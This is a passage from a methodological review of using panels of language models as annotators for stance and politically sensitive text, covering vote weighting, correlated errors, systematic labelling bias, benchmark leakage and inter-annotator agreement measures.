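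*Replacing Judges with Juries*, a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, found that panels of smaller models beat single large judges on six datasets, which seems to conflict with Kohli's result. According to Kohli, that study compared its panels with the average individual judge. Kohli's nine models average 67.5% on MNLI, and their vote beat that average by 4.5 points. Without human-labelled texts, a researcher can't tell which model is best, so a panel reduces the risk of relying on a poor one. With a few hundred labelled texts, picking the best model will often do as well and needs a ninth as many calls.

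Kohli tested textual inference, not stance, where the correlation could be higher or lower. The measurement can be repeated with a few hundred items, since n_eff settled after 200 to 300. Legal questions gave similar results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote over 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the votes don't show which model to believe.

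### Weighting the votes

Giving better annotators more weight can improve on a simple vote. If two labels are equally common and annotators err independently, the ideal weight for an annotator who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). This weight is 0.85 for an annotator who is right 70% of the time, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%.

Researchers rarely know these accuracies in advance. The Dawid-Skene model, from 1979, estimates them without any reference labels. It assumes that every text has one true label, which nobody observes, and that every annotator has a fixed confusion matrix. The program then alternates between two estimates:

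1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each text's label.
2. Use the guesses to estimate each annotator's confusion matrix and how common each label is.
3. Use the matrices to recompute the probability of each label for every text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the annotators' evidence, which is correct only if they err independently. Suppose models A and B are each right 80% of the time and model C 90% of the time, with two equally common labels. A and B label a text Favor, and C labels it Against. A's label multiplies the odds of Favor by 4, B's multiplies them by 4 again, and C's divides them by 9. The odds are then 16 to 9, so step 3 gives Favor a 64% probability. If B is a copy of A, its label adds no evidence. The odds should then be 4 to 9, which gives Against a 69% probability.

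Step 2 makes this worse because the program estimates each model's accuracy from its agreement with the others. Models that share a mistake therefore look more reliable, and a model that correctly disagrees with them looks less so. In Kohli's tests, Dawid-Skene scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the plain vote's 72.0%, and its largest gain over the plain vote was 0.8 points, on AlphaNLI. Weighting each model by its accuracy on other items with human labels gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other two datasets.

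The assumption of one true label also fits contested text poorly. If a post has two defensible readings, the program has to treat the annotators who chose one of them as mistaken and lower its estimate of their accuracy.

Some pipelines set the weights by hand. *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) uses a panel to find products filed under the wrong category, with weights of 1.0 for a policy expert, 2.0 for a data analyst and 0.5 for a pattern detector. The system flags an error when the weighted votes reach 2.0. The data analyst can reach this threshold alone and the other two together can't, so the panel always returns the data analyst's vote. The system scored an F1 of 0.99, but the analyst's main evidence is the distance between the listed category and the true one, which a program can compute only if it already has the true category. The score is therefore not evidence that weighted voting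 works. When weights are set by hand, it helps to check which combinations of votes can change the outcome.

### Modelling the dependence between voters

Another approach keeps the hidden true label but drops the assumption of independence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from the physics of magnets, in which neighbouring particles tend to line up. For a question with two labels, the probability of a set of votes given the true label is proportional to:

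exp( Σ hⱼ vⱼ + Σ wⱼₖ vⱼ vₖ )

Here vⱼ is 1 if model j votes yes and 0 if it votes no, and hⱼ is that model's own tendency to vote yes. The second sum runs over pairs of models, and wⱼₖ is positive when two models both vote yes more often than their separate tendencies would produce. If every wⱼₖ is zero, the formula reduces to the independent case.

If the pair terms are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the estimated weights account for redundant agreement. If they differ between labels, the pattern of agreement is also evidence. Suppose the models tend to agree with each other, whether on yes or on no, when the true label is yes, but tend to split when it is no. Even if each vote alone were no better than chance, how much the models agree would reveal the label. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in such cases, as more models are added, the best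 rule's error rate falls to zero, while a rule that assumes independence keeps making errors.

They also give an example with three annotators, two of whom give the same label 93% of the time. For one pattern of votes, a method that assumes the annotators' errors are independent gives the label yes a probability of 96.8%, even though it has the correct accuracy for each annotator. The true probability is 3.8%. The example proves that an error this large is possible, but it is extreme. The two similar annotators vote yes more than 90% of the time when the answer is no, and the pattern would occur in about one text in 400.

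The evidence from real data is more useful. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek judged whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is accurate. The program made all its estimates from the models' votes alone. The table shows accuracy averaged over 20 random trials.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
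| Weighted votes, assuming independence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Ising model, same pair terms for both labels | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Ising model, separate pair terms for each label | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The full Ising model beat the weighted vote by 7 to 8 points on every task. This seems to conflict with Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can recover what is lost when votes are correlated. Kohli tested one method that takes correlations into account, and it was unstable, gaining 1.4 points on a separate set of preference judgments and losing 2.5 on AlphaNLI. But that method still added up one weight per model, while the full Ising model can also use information about which models agree with each other. The tasks differ too, so settling the question would require testing both methods on the same votes.

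The table leaves out the best single model, so a researcher can't tell whether the Ising vote beats it. The tests also cover only two labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that an extension called the Potts model handles more than two, but stance with a Neutral label would need many more pair terms, and estimating them takes a lot of text. They trained on 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled texts per task, which is easy to collect for a popular target but hard for a small event.

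### Specialists on one model

The panels above mix models. A specialist pipeline usually runs every role on one model, as Zhang and colleagues did in each MSME run, so there is more reason to expect shared errors. The closest measurement is in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), where a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert persona read the same evidence and checked whether it supported a claim. Their errors correlated at 0.52 between skeptic and advocate, 0.65 between skeptic and expert, and 0.86 between advocate and expert. At the mean correlation of 0.67, three roles are worth about 1.3 independent votes.

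The skeptic was the most useful addition. On two harder datasets, its correlation with the advocate fell to 0.29 and 0.38, while the advocate and the domain expert stayed closely correlated on every dataset. A role told to look for the opposite answer may add more than another kind of expertise. But two nearly identical roles can outvote it, as happened in this system, which took a majority vote before the skeptic could object.

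*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a pilot on tool-use tasks in which splitting the work into three roles on one model brought no gain. With two different models, performance improved when the stronger model checked the weaker one's plan and fell when they swapped roles. The pilot used a single benchmark, so it is only weak evidence for giving the checking role to the stronger model.

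MSME's experts also share the facts that the Knowledge Expert keeps, so a false one can mislead all of them. Suppose each expert is right on 80% of posts when the kept facts are sound and on 40% when one of them is false. A vote is then right on 89.6% of posts with sound facts, but on only 35.2% of posts with a false one, which is worse than a single expert.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses a mathematical model of such pipelines to show that how far a mistake spreads depends on where it enters and which later roles receive it. In MSME, if the Pragmatic Expert misreads a joke, the mistake reaches only the judge, whereas in COLA a mistake by any analyst can enter the argument for each label.

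### How a wrong message overrides a right answer

A model could ignore a bad message from an earlier one. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often models do this in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. One model answered a question and passed its answer and reasoning to a second model, which had its own evidence. The tasks were four sets of questions about texts and one set of database queries, and five models took turns as the receiver. They first established which questions each receiver could answer alone.

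After reading the message, the receiver changed 297 of 2,667 such answers (11.1%) to a wrong one. The rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of 82 cases that Gong and colleagues examined, the receiver had copied the specific wrong answer in the message. Correct messages also helped receivers with questions they would otherwise have missed, so cutting off communication isn't a solution. When the first model was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points.

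Several simple defences failed. Receivers were about as likely to accept the error when the message was labelled as unverified tool output. Telling them to put the evidence first didn't help, and neither did letting them answer before reading the message. Pointing out exactly where the error was did help, but someone must already have found it.

When Gong and colleagues changed only the stated conclusion in a message and left the rest of the reasoning alone, accuracy changed significantly in four of nine combinations of model and task. This result is directly relevant to the design of specialist prompts, and it fits with SMART-D's better results when its workers gave reasons without naming a label. But these questions had one right answer, and a stance judge usually reads several analyses instead of one message, so the 11% may not carry over.

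The judge at the end of a pipeline is also poorly placed to catch early mistakes. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false claims through a chain of specialist roles that wrote financial analyses. Without a check, 60.7% of the false claims survived to the end, compared with 58.4% when there was a check at the end. By then, earlier roles had turned the figures into confident prose and dropped the information needed to check them. The share of false claims that no later check could catch rose from 24.6% at the first handover to 89.3% at the last.

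MSME has the same weakness, because its judge receives the kept facts but not the passages they came from. Before the facts go to the other experts, a short program could check that each kept sentence appears in the retrieved text, without any extra model calls. This would have caught the restated volcano tweet, but it wouldn't catch a false sentence that was already on the web page. The MSME tests don't show how often such a sentence changes a label.

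### When a mixed panel does help

Choosing voters for their differences gives a small but fairly steady gain. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models picked for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups' majority votes gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct answers on nine, by 0.1 to 2.6 per 100 questions. On the hardest benchmark, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they left more questions without a majority. For stance labelling, that could be an advantage if a person reads the posts left without a majority.

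Differences between personas can help too, at least when readers may legitimately interpret a text differently. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) tested two groups of personas on judging how similar stories are. The personas in the more distinctly written group were less accurate individually, but their errors were 19% less correlated, so they gained more from a majority vote. With voting, the two groups scored 75.3% and 76.0%. A vote across different models scored 75.8%, while the best individual scored 67.7%. The best combination of eight voters found by a search scored 82.0% on the texts used for the search, but had no meaningful advantage on new ones. A researcher who tries many combinations and reports the best one should therefore expect its advantage to shrink on new texts.

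The most direct evidence on stance comes from *LLM Chain Ensembles for Scalable and Accurate Data Annotation* (Farr, Manzonelli and colleagues, 2024), which arranges models from cheap to expensive. The first model labels every post, keeps the third of posts it is most confident about and passes on the rest. The second labels those and keeps half of them, and the last labels what remains. A model's confidence is the gap between the log probabilities of its top two labels. Because models differ in overall confidence, the program ranks each model's posts by confidence and gives each post the label with the highest relative rank.

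Farr and colleagues tested a chain of Llama 3.1, Flan-UL2 and GPT-4o, in which a model forwards the posts it is unsure about to the next model. The chain beat the best single model on stance (a macro-F1 of 78.2 against 76.8), political ideology (62.6 against 60.9) and misinformation (80.9 against 79.0), and GPT-4o read only a third of the posts. With random forwarding, the stance score fell to 73.9, so most of the benefit came from forwarding the posts a model was unsure about. A chain with two weaker models scored 72.4 on stance, well below GPT-4o alone. Farr and colleagues chose the models in the better chain because they had done consistently well on these tasks, which may slightly inflate its scores.

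Passing labels between models worked less well on propaganda, which people often disagree about. *Council of LLMs* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 200 sentences from news articles and 200 from journalists' posts on X, half of them propaganda. Three GPT models first labelled each sentence separately and gave reasons. Each model then read all the labels and reasons, without the models' names, and decided again. Three open models went through the same procedure. Because the models label again instead of voting, the procedure tests whether a model can make good use of the others' opinions.

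| F1 (GPT models) | News, alone | News, after reading the others | X posts, alone | X posts, after reading the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

After reading the other models' labels, the stronger models got worse and the weakest improved. The best result after reading did not beat the best model alone in any setting. The open models showed the same pattern. Much of the decline comes from a shared bias, which the models reinforced in one another. All the GPT models called too many news sentences propaganda, most often because of emotionally loaded words. On its own, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 45 of the 100 ordinary news sentences, and after reading the other models' labels it flagged 57.

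Human labels helped GPT-4o more than labels from other models did. Two people had labelled each of the posts from X, and reading both their labels raised the model's F1 from 0.76 to 0.84. With one person's labels and GPT-4.1's, it reached 0.79. People's errors are less like the model's, but this test exaggerates the benefit of using their labels. The reference labels came from the same round of annotation, in which a third person settled the final label after the first two. GPT-4o was therefore reading labels that had helped determine the reference labels, and wherever the two people agreed it could score well by copying them. With 200 sentences, differences of two or three points could also be chance. A fairer test would give the model labels from people who had no part in making the reference labels.

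## Systematic labelling errors on politically sensitive text

The GPT models that mistook ordinary news for propaganda all erred in the same direction, which harms a study more than scattered errors do. Suppose 300 of 1,000 posts are hostile. A model that labels 50 hostile posts as harmless and 50 harmless posts as hostile makes 100 mistakes, but its estimate of the hostile share is still 30%. A model that labels 60 harmless posts as hostile and makes no other mistakes gives an estimate of 36%. Labelling a hundred times as many posts would not remove that six-point error.

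Two rates show the direction of the errors. The false benign rate (FBR) is the share of harmful texts that the model labels harmless. The false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of harmless texts that it labels harmful. If p is the share of harmful texts according to the reference labels, then:

share the model reports = p × (1 − FBR) + (1 − p) × FAR

### Three patterns in three small models

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) measured both rates for Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, three open models with 7 billion parameters each. The models labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Kotte ran every task with four prompts: a plain one, one that stresses safety and fairness, one that describes the model as a classification function with no opinions, and one that allows brief reasoning before the answer. The table gives percentages for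 the plain prompt.

| Model | Hate speech, FBR | Hate speech, FAR | Tweets labelled hateful (reference 43.0) | Offensive language, FBR | Offensive language, FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6 | 23.9 | 43.0 | 72.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 5.1 | 60.4 | 75.2 | 31.2 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5 | 53.3 | 70.6 | 26.3 | 18.1 |

Zephyr applied the offensive label too rarely, which Kotte calls leniency bias. Mistral and Qwen applied the hate-speech label too often, which Kotte calls overcorrection. But the same model can err in both directions, as Mistral and Qwen also missed offensive tweets more often than they wrongly flagged harmless ones.

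Zephyr's hate-speech share matches the reference exactly, but only by accident. Of the 500 tweets, 215 are hateful. Zephyr missed about 68 of them and wrongly flagged about 68 others, so the errors cancelled. With the same error rates, they would not cancel in a set with a different share of hateful tweets. Zephyr would label 33% of tweets as hateful in a set where 20% are, and 55% in a set where 70% are, so a rise of 50 points would look like a rise of 22. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the share, but one who checks only the total would not notice the problem.

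The abortion task has 280 tweets from the SemEval-2016 data, of which 67.5% are Against, 16.4% Favor and 16.1% None. All three models labelled far too few tweets as Against, whatever the prompt.

| Tweets labelled Against (%) | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Safety prompt | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| No-opinions prompt | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Reasoning first | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

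The models moved tweets from Against towards None, which Kotte calls neutrality bias. A study that used Zephyr's labels would describe a strongly opposed set of tweets as mixed. Mistral's figure also varies by almost 17 points across the four prompts, and a researcher could defend using any of them.

Kotte interprets the three patterns as social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the answer that people would approve of, which training on human preferences may strengthen. The audit can't confirm this because the three models differ in base model, data and training all at once. The abortion pattern also has a simpler possible explanation. The prompts ask for the author's stance "toward abortion" without defining the labels, while the 2016 annotators counted a tweet as Against if a reader could infer opposition from it. Without that rule, a model might label a tweet None unless it stated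 opposition openly. Adding the rule to the prompt would test this.

The stance result covers one topic on one platform. With 280 tweets, chance can move a share by about six points either way, so small differences between prompts mean little. Chance can't explain gaps of 24 to 40 points, though. Kotte recommends checking 50 to 100 labelled texts before a large job, which is enough to catch errors of this size but not errors of five points.

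### Harmful labels on larger models

In studies of larger models from 2025 and 2026, the direction of error still depends on the model and the prompt. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) looked for hostility to immigrants in 25,974 TikTok comments on the accounts of German parties. GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of the comments when the prompt asked for one overall judgment. It flagged 21.8% when the prompt asked two questions. The first was whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and the second was whether it portrays these groups negatively. Qwen3.5, an open model with 122 billion parameters, flagged 30.6% even with the two questions. Only GPT-5.2 with two questions matched the human balance between false positives and false negatives. The other versions flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition,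 where criticism of a policy is easy to confuse with hostility to a group.

Hakimi and colleagues point out that 21.8% is close to the 21.7% that people flagged in the reference sample. This comparison favours the model because the sample deliberately included extra comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged with the one-question prompt. The share that people would flag among all the comments is therefore probably lower.

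Newer models can also match the human total while mislabelling many individual comments. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the researchers set Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models to flag 7.5% of a sample of 60,668 news-site comments, the same share that people had labelled toxic. The models caught only 37% and 38% of the toxic comments, and the other comments they flagged were harmless.

GPT-5.1 made more balanced errors on posts that combine images and text, with a false alarm rate of 22% and a false benign rate of 17% in *Beyond Hate* (2026). Open models that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task rarely raised false alarms but missed much more. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 often labelled harmless texts as hate speech, but did so less when the prompt defined the term.

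### The Neutral label

Strong models now rarely confuse support with opposition, but they often misjudge whether a text takes a stance at all. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and three cheaper models on 2,584 turns from Chinese conversations. GPT-5.6 mislabelled 655. It swapped Favor and Against in 35 of these, and the other 620 errors involved Neutral. Claude Sonnet 5 made 101 swaps and 609 errors involving Neutral. Qwen3.8-Flash, one of the cheaper models, made 462 swaps.

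These counts combine both directions, such as Favor labelled Neutral and Neutral labelled Favor, so they don't show whether the newer models soften strong stances as Kotte's models did. The prompts also told the models to choose Neutral when a text is too ambiguous to call, so the label covers both texts without a stance and texts whose stance is disputed. On VAST, an English dataset that Li and colleagues also used, all five models scored highest on Neutral, with F1 scores between 78 and 84. VAST's Neutral label includes texts unrelated to their target, which are easy to spot.

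Zhang and colleagues tested how much MSME's staged pipeline helps by scoring four versions of the method with GPT-3.5, on the Neutral label and on texts that contain rhetorical devices. The single expert in the table is the Label Expert for Neutral and the Pragmatic Expert for rhetorical texts.

| | Bare prompt | Background and definitions | One expert | Full MSME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, SemEval-2016 | 46.7 | 52.3 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
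| Neutral, Weibo-SD | 38.1 | 45.2 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| Rhetorical texts, SemEval-2016 | 55.2 | 63.2 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| Rhetorical texts, P-Stance | 68.1 | 75.5 | 80.1 | 82.4 |
| Rhetorical texts, Weibo-SD | 43.3 | 50.6 | 58.7 | 64.0 |

MSME adds 14 to 17 points to the F1 for Neutral, but it improves the other labels just as much, which weakens Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that it excels at neutral text. On SemEval-2016, the average F1 for Favor and Against rises from 59.5 to 74.7, so Neutral is still about 14 points behind. On Weibo-SD, the overall scores imply that Favor and Against rise from about 53 to about 75, which widens the gap from roughly 15 points to 21. F1 also doesn't show whether a model uses Neutral too often or too rarely, since either lowers the score. Researchers should therefore report precision and recall for Neutral separately, because high recall with low precision indicates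 neutrality bias.

### Irony and quotation

The full MSME scores three to five points lower on rhetorical texts than on all texts. This gap understates how much harder rhetorical texts are, because they make up most of the full datasets. Sarcasm also causes worse mistakes than vagueness does, because a model that takes a sarcastic post literally will often label it with the opposite stance. If one side of a dispute uses more sarcasm than the other, these errors won't cancel out.

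A model that recognises irony well can still label stance poorly. Zephyr was the best of Kotte's three models at labelling irony (macro-F1 0.80) but the worst at labelling stance on abortion (0.47).

Quotation causes similar errors. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model MiniMax mislabelled 27 of 173 texts that quote hate speech to challenge it. In its explanations, it identified the quotation but still counted the quoted words against the text. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, found that models labelling news posts about Israel and Palestine confused the views of a quoted speaker with those of the author. They report a kappa of 0.34 between GPT-5 and the human labels on a seven-way bias label, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 among the human annotators. In a stance study, confusing speaker and author would count some critics who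 quote a politician as supporters.

### Whether errors favour a side

In Kotte's abortion result, the missed Against tweets make the tweets look more liberal than they are. That could be a left-wing bias in the models, but the design of the dataset makes it hard to tell. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, compared F1 on left-leaning and right-leaning stances, using models from 2023 and earlier. On SemEval-2016, most models scored higher on the left-leaning stances. But every stance counted as left-leaning in that dataset is a Favor label, such as support for Clinton, and every right-leaning one is an Against label, so a model that is just worse at Against would look biased to the left.

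The tweets about the 2016 election are a better test because each political side includes both support and opposition. For example, support for Trump and opposition to Clinton both count as right-leaning. Most models scored higher on the right-leaning stances in these tweets, but on news articles they scored higher on left-leaning ones. Asking the models to consider a text's political bias before labelling it didn't remove the differences.

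Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, changing only the party. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos and made five versions of each, one with no party name and four attributing it to different parties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models then labelled every version as positive, neutral or negative about immigration. The table shows the change in percentage points from the version that names no party.

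| Party named | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

An earlier experiment gave the same statements to ten human coders. Naming the Greens or the Freedom Party also shifted the coders' labels. Naming the Social Democrats or the centre-right People's Party shifted the models' labels but had no significant effect on the coders'. Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names sway models more than people. The evidence for this is good for the two centrist parties, but the size of the difference depends on the statistical model used. For the Greens, one version of their analysis puts the models' shift at the 13.9 points above and another at 45.6, compared with 22 for the human coders.

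Whether a party's name should influence a label depends on what the researcher wants to measure. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" is vague, and knowing that the far right wrote it is evidence about what it means. But a study of whether parties have changed their language would be circular if the labels came partly from the parties' reputations. In that case, the researcher should remove party names before labelling. This isn't possible when the target is a politician, and the name alone may affect the label. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) put different politicians' names into identical sentences, and the models assigned more positive sentiment to left-leaning politicians and more negative sentiment to far-right ones.

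Other studies find little or no partisan difference. *PolBiX* (2025) found that judgmental wording affected how six models rated the truth of claims more than political leaning did, although a few models showed some political bias. In *Conflict or Strategy?*, Sobhy (2026) used three large open models to label 28,592 French headlines about the radical-left La France insoumise and the radical-right Rassemblement National. Two people checked 400 headlines without seeing the models' labels, and errors in labelling a party as aggressor or target were about equal for the two parties. Labels that call for a value judgment were less stable. On whether a headline treats a party as illegitimate or to blame, one of the three models reversed the direction of the difference between the parties.

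The differences between these findings are easier to explain by task than by model. Bias is clearest when the text gives little information and the model infers the rest from a name. It is weak when the label depends on the wording, such as a verb of attack. Cues other than party can also mislead a model. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) found that models wrongly associated African American dialect with opposition to Donald Trump, and simple writing with support for marijuana. A study comparing opinions across social groups could therefore find differences that come from the labelling model.

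Some apparent differences in error rates between groups come from the test texts. GLM, one of the models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the researchers kept the sentence the same and changed only the group, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Differences between groups in how often models missed hate mostly remained.

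### Whether the models have seen the answers

The SemEval-2016 tweets and their labels have been public since 2016, so a model's training data may include them. This overlap, called benchmark leakage, would make scores on these tweets higher than scores on new posts. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that ChatGPT reproduced the opening lines of CoNLL-2003, another public dataset, used for finding names in text, with the labels.

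The evidence for stance data is weaker. Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, repeated an evaluation of ChatGPT that other researchers had published in December 2022, using the same prompt and 860 SemEval tweets. The F-avg scores were:

| Target | Original evaluation | 30 January 2023 version | 13 February 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 78.0 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
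| Feminist movement | 72.6 | 80.8 | 72.0 |
| Legalization of abortion | 59.3 | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Aiyappa and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the January version on the queries from the first evaluation, but say they cannot prove this or rule it out. If it did, the February drop is hard to explain. They also put many tweets in one chat session for the January version but started a new session for each tweet for the February version, which might explain part of the change. On P-Stance, the February version scored only 0.3 points higher than in the original evaluation.

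Some of the worst SemEval-2016 scores are also evidence against simple memorisation. In COLA's paper, GPT-3.5 scored 9.1 on atheism with the bare prompt, which is hard to explain if it could recall the labels. But partial leakage can still matter, and newer models are more likely to have been trained on the data. Leakage probably raises the scores of both a bare prompt and a staged pipeline, so it casts more doubt on the scores than on the gain from the pipeline. The best protection is to test on posts written after a model's training data ends. Hakimi and colleagues reduced the risk by collecting new comments from January 2024 to September 2025 instead of using an existing benchmark.

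### Separating model faults from ambiguous tasks

Some of the errors in these studies may not be due to the model, because people following the same codebook would make them too. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to estimate how many, for labels that have an order, such as a scale from 1 to 4. They call an error of one step boundary ambiguity and an error of two or more steps conceptual misidentification. If Neutral counts as the midpoint between Favor and Against, GPT-5.6 made 620 boundary errors and 35 conceptual ones on the Chinese conversations.

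Once the reference labels exist, two new people label a small sample with the model's instructions. Their error rate stands for the difficulty of the task. For each type of error, with h as the human error rate and m as the model's:

task-driven error = h × m / (h + m)

The rest of m counts as error specific to the model. Suppose people make boundary errors on 10% of texts and a model makes them on 30%. The task-driven part of the model's error rate is 0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 7.5%, and the remaining 22.5% is specific to the model.

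Xu and colleagues tested this on four education tasks, such as rating how far a teacher builds on a student's remark. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5 on all four, but the task-driven part of the error changed by less than one percentage point. They conclude that better models remove model faults but not the task's ambiguity, which limits accuracy whatever the prompt.

Much of that stability comes from the formula. In the example above, if a newer model makes boundary errors on only 20% of texts, the task-driven part falls from 7.5% to 6.7% and the model's own part from 22.5% to 13.3%. The task-driven part barely changes, whatever the cause of the improvement. The formula also attributes half of the model's errors to the model itself when it errs exactly as often as people do. It uses only the overall error rates, not whether the model and people fail on the same texts, although *Observational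 Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that models and people mostly disagree on the texts that also divide people. Comparing the errors text by text would be a better test, and the two new annotators' labels make it possible.

Xu and colleagues also report results for only 20 texts per task, so one text changes an annotator's error rate by five percentage points, although they found similar patterns with 30 and 40. The method assumes that the reference labels are right, but the right label is what people dispute in contested text.

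The distinction between types of error is more useful than the formula. Two hundred extra labelled examples helped most on the teacher task, where people's errors were mainly boundary errors. Prompting helped little with classifying tutors' moves in a dialogue, where people's errors were mainly conceptual. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but Xu and colleagues sensibly advise adding examples near the boundary when the confused labels are one step apart, and rewriting the definitions when they are further apart.

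## Measuring agreement with human annotators

Error rates such as the false alarm rate rely on the assumption that the reference labels are correct. This assumption is weak for contested text, because another careful annotator using the same codebook would label some of it differently. Researchers therefore also compare how well the model agrees with annotators to how well the annotators agree with one another.

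### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of texts that two annotators label the same way. It is misleadingly high when one label is rare. If two people each mark 5 posts out of 100 as hostile and choose them at random, they will still agree on about 90% of the posts.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

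Chance agreement is the agreement two annotators would reach if each used every label the same number of times but assigned the labels to posts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented pairs of annotators, each of which agrees on 90 of 100 posts.

| | Each marks 10% hostile | Each marks 50% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both say hostile | 5 | 45 |
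| Only one says hostile | 10 | 10 |
| Both say harmless | 85 | 45 |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first pair, the annotators would agree by chance on hostile for 1% of posts (0.1 × 0.1) and on harmless for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In the second pair, chance agreement is 50% (25% + 25%), so kappa is 0.80.

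The rare label lowers the score because most of the agreement is about harmless posts. When one annotator in the first pair calls a post hostile, the other agrees half the time, compared with nine times in ten in the second pair. This difference matters to anyone studying hostile posts. But the rare label also makes the score more sensitive to individual labels. If one annotator changed a single label so that the first pair agreed on a sixth hostile post, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.52. The same change in the second pair would only raise it from 0.80 to 0.82.

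Real data show the same effect. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), two experts labelled 100 replies that AI models gave when a user disputed their answer. The experts agreed on 82% of the replies when judging whose authority the reply relied on (the model's own, an outside source's or the user's), and on 69% when judging whether the model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim. The kappas were almost the same, at 0.56 and 0.54. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 59% on the first question and 33% on the second.

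Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha pools everyone's labels to calculate how much disagreement to expect by chance. For the two invented pairs it gives 0.45 and 0.80, nearly the same as kappa. Its advantages are that it handles more than two annotators and missing labels, and that it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. For stance, a researcher can count Favor versus Against as a worse disagreement than either of them versus Neutral.

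Weighting some disagreements more heavily than others can change alpha very little, as in the Reddit data of Togay and colleagues. Two annotators named the same target for 568 posts and gave the same stance for 385 of them, or 68%. The published counts imply an alpha of about 0.49 for stance if all disagreements count equally, and about 0.51 if a disagreement between Favor and Against counts four times as much as one involving Neutral. The change is small because 149 of the 183 disagreements involved Neutral. Neutral was also a common label, which makes chance agreement fairly high.

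Researchers disagree about how much agreement is enough. Under a common rule of thumb, anything from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommends relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between about 0.67 and 0.80. Much published work on political text falls short of his standard.

### Human-human agreement as the yardstick

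An alpha of 0.5 between a model and a person could mean that the model is poor or that the task is hard. Measuring how well people agree with one another on the same texts, using the same codebook, helps to tell which. In the test by Banik and colleagues on news about Israel and Palestine, GPT-5 agreed with people much less than the people agreed with one another, so it did worse than a person would have.

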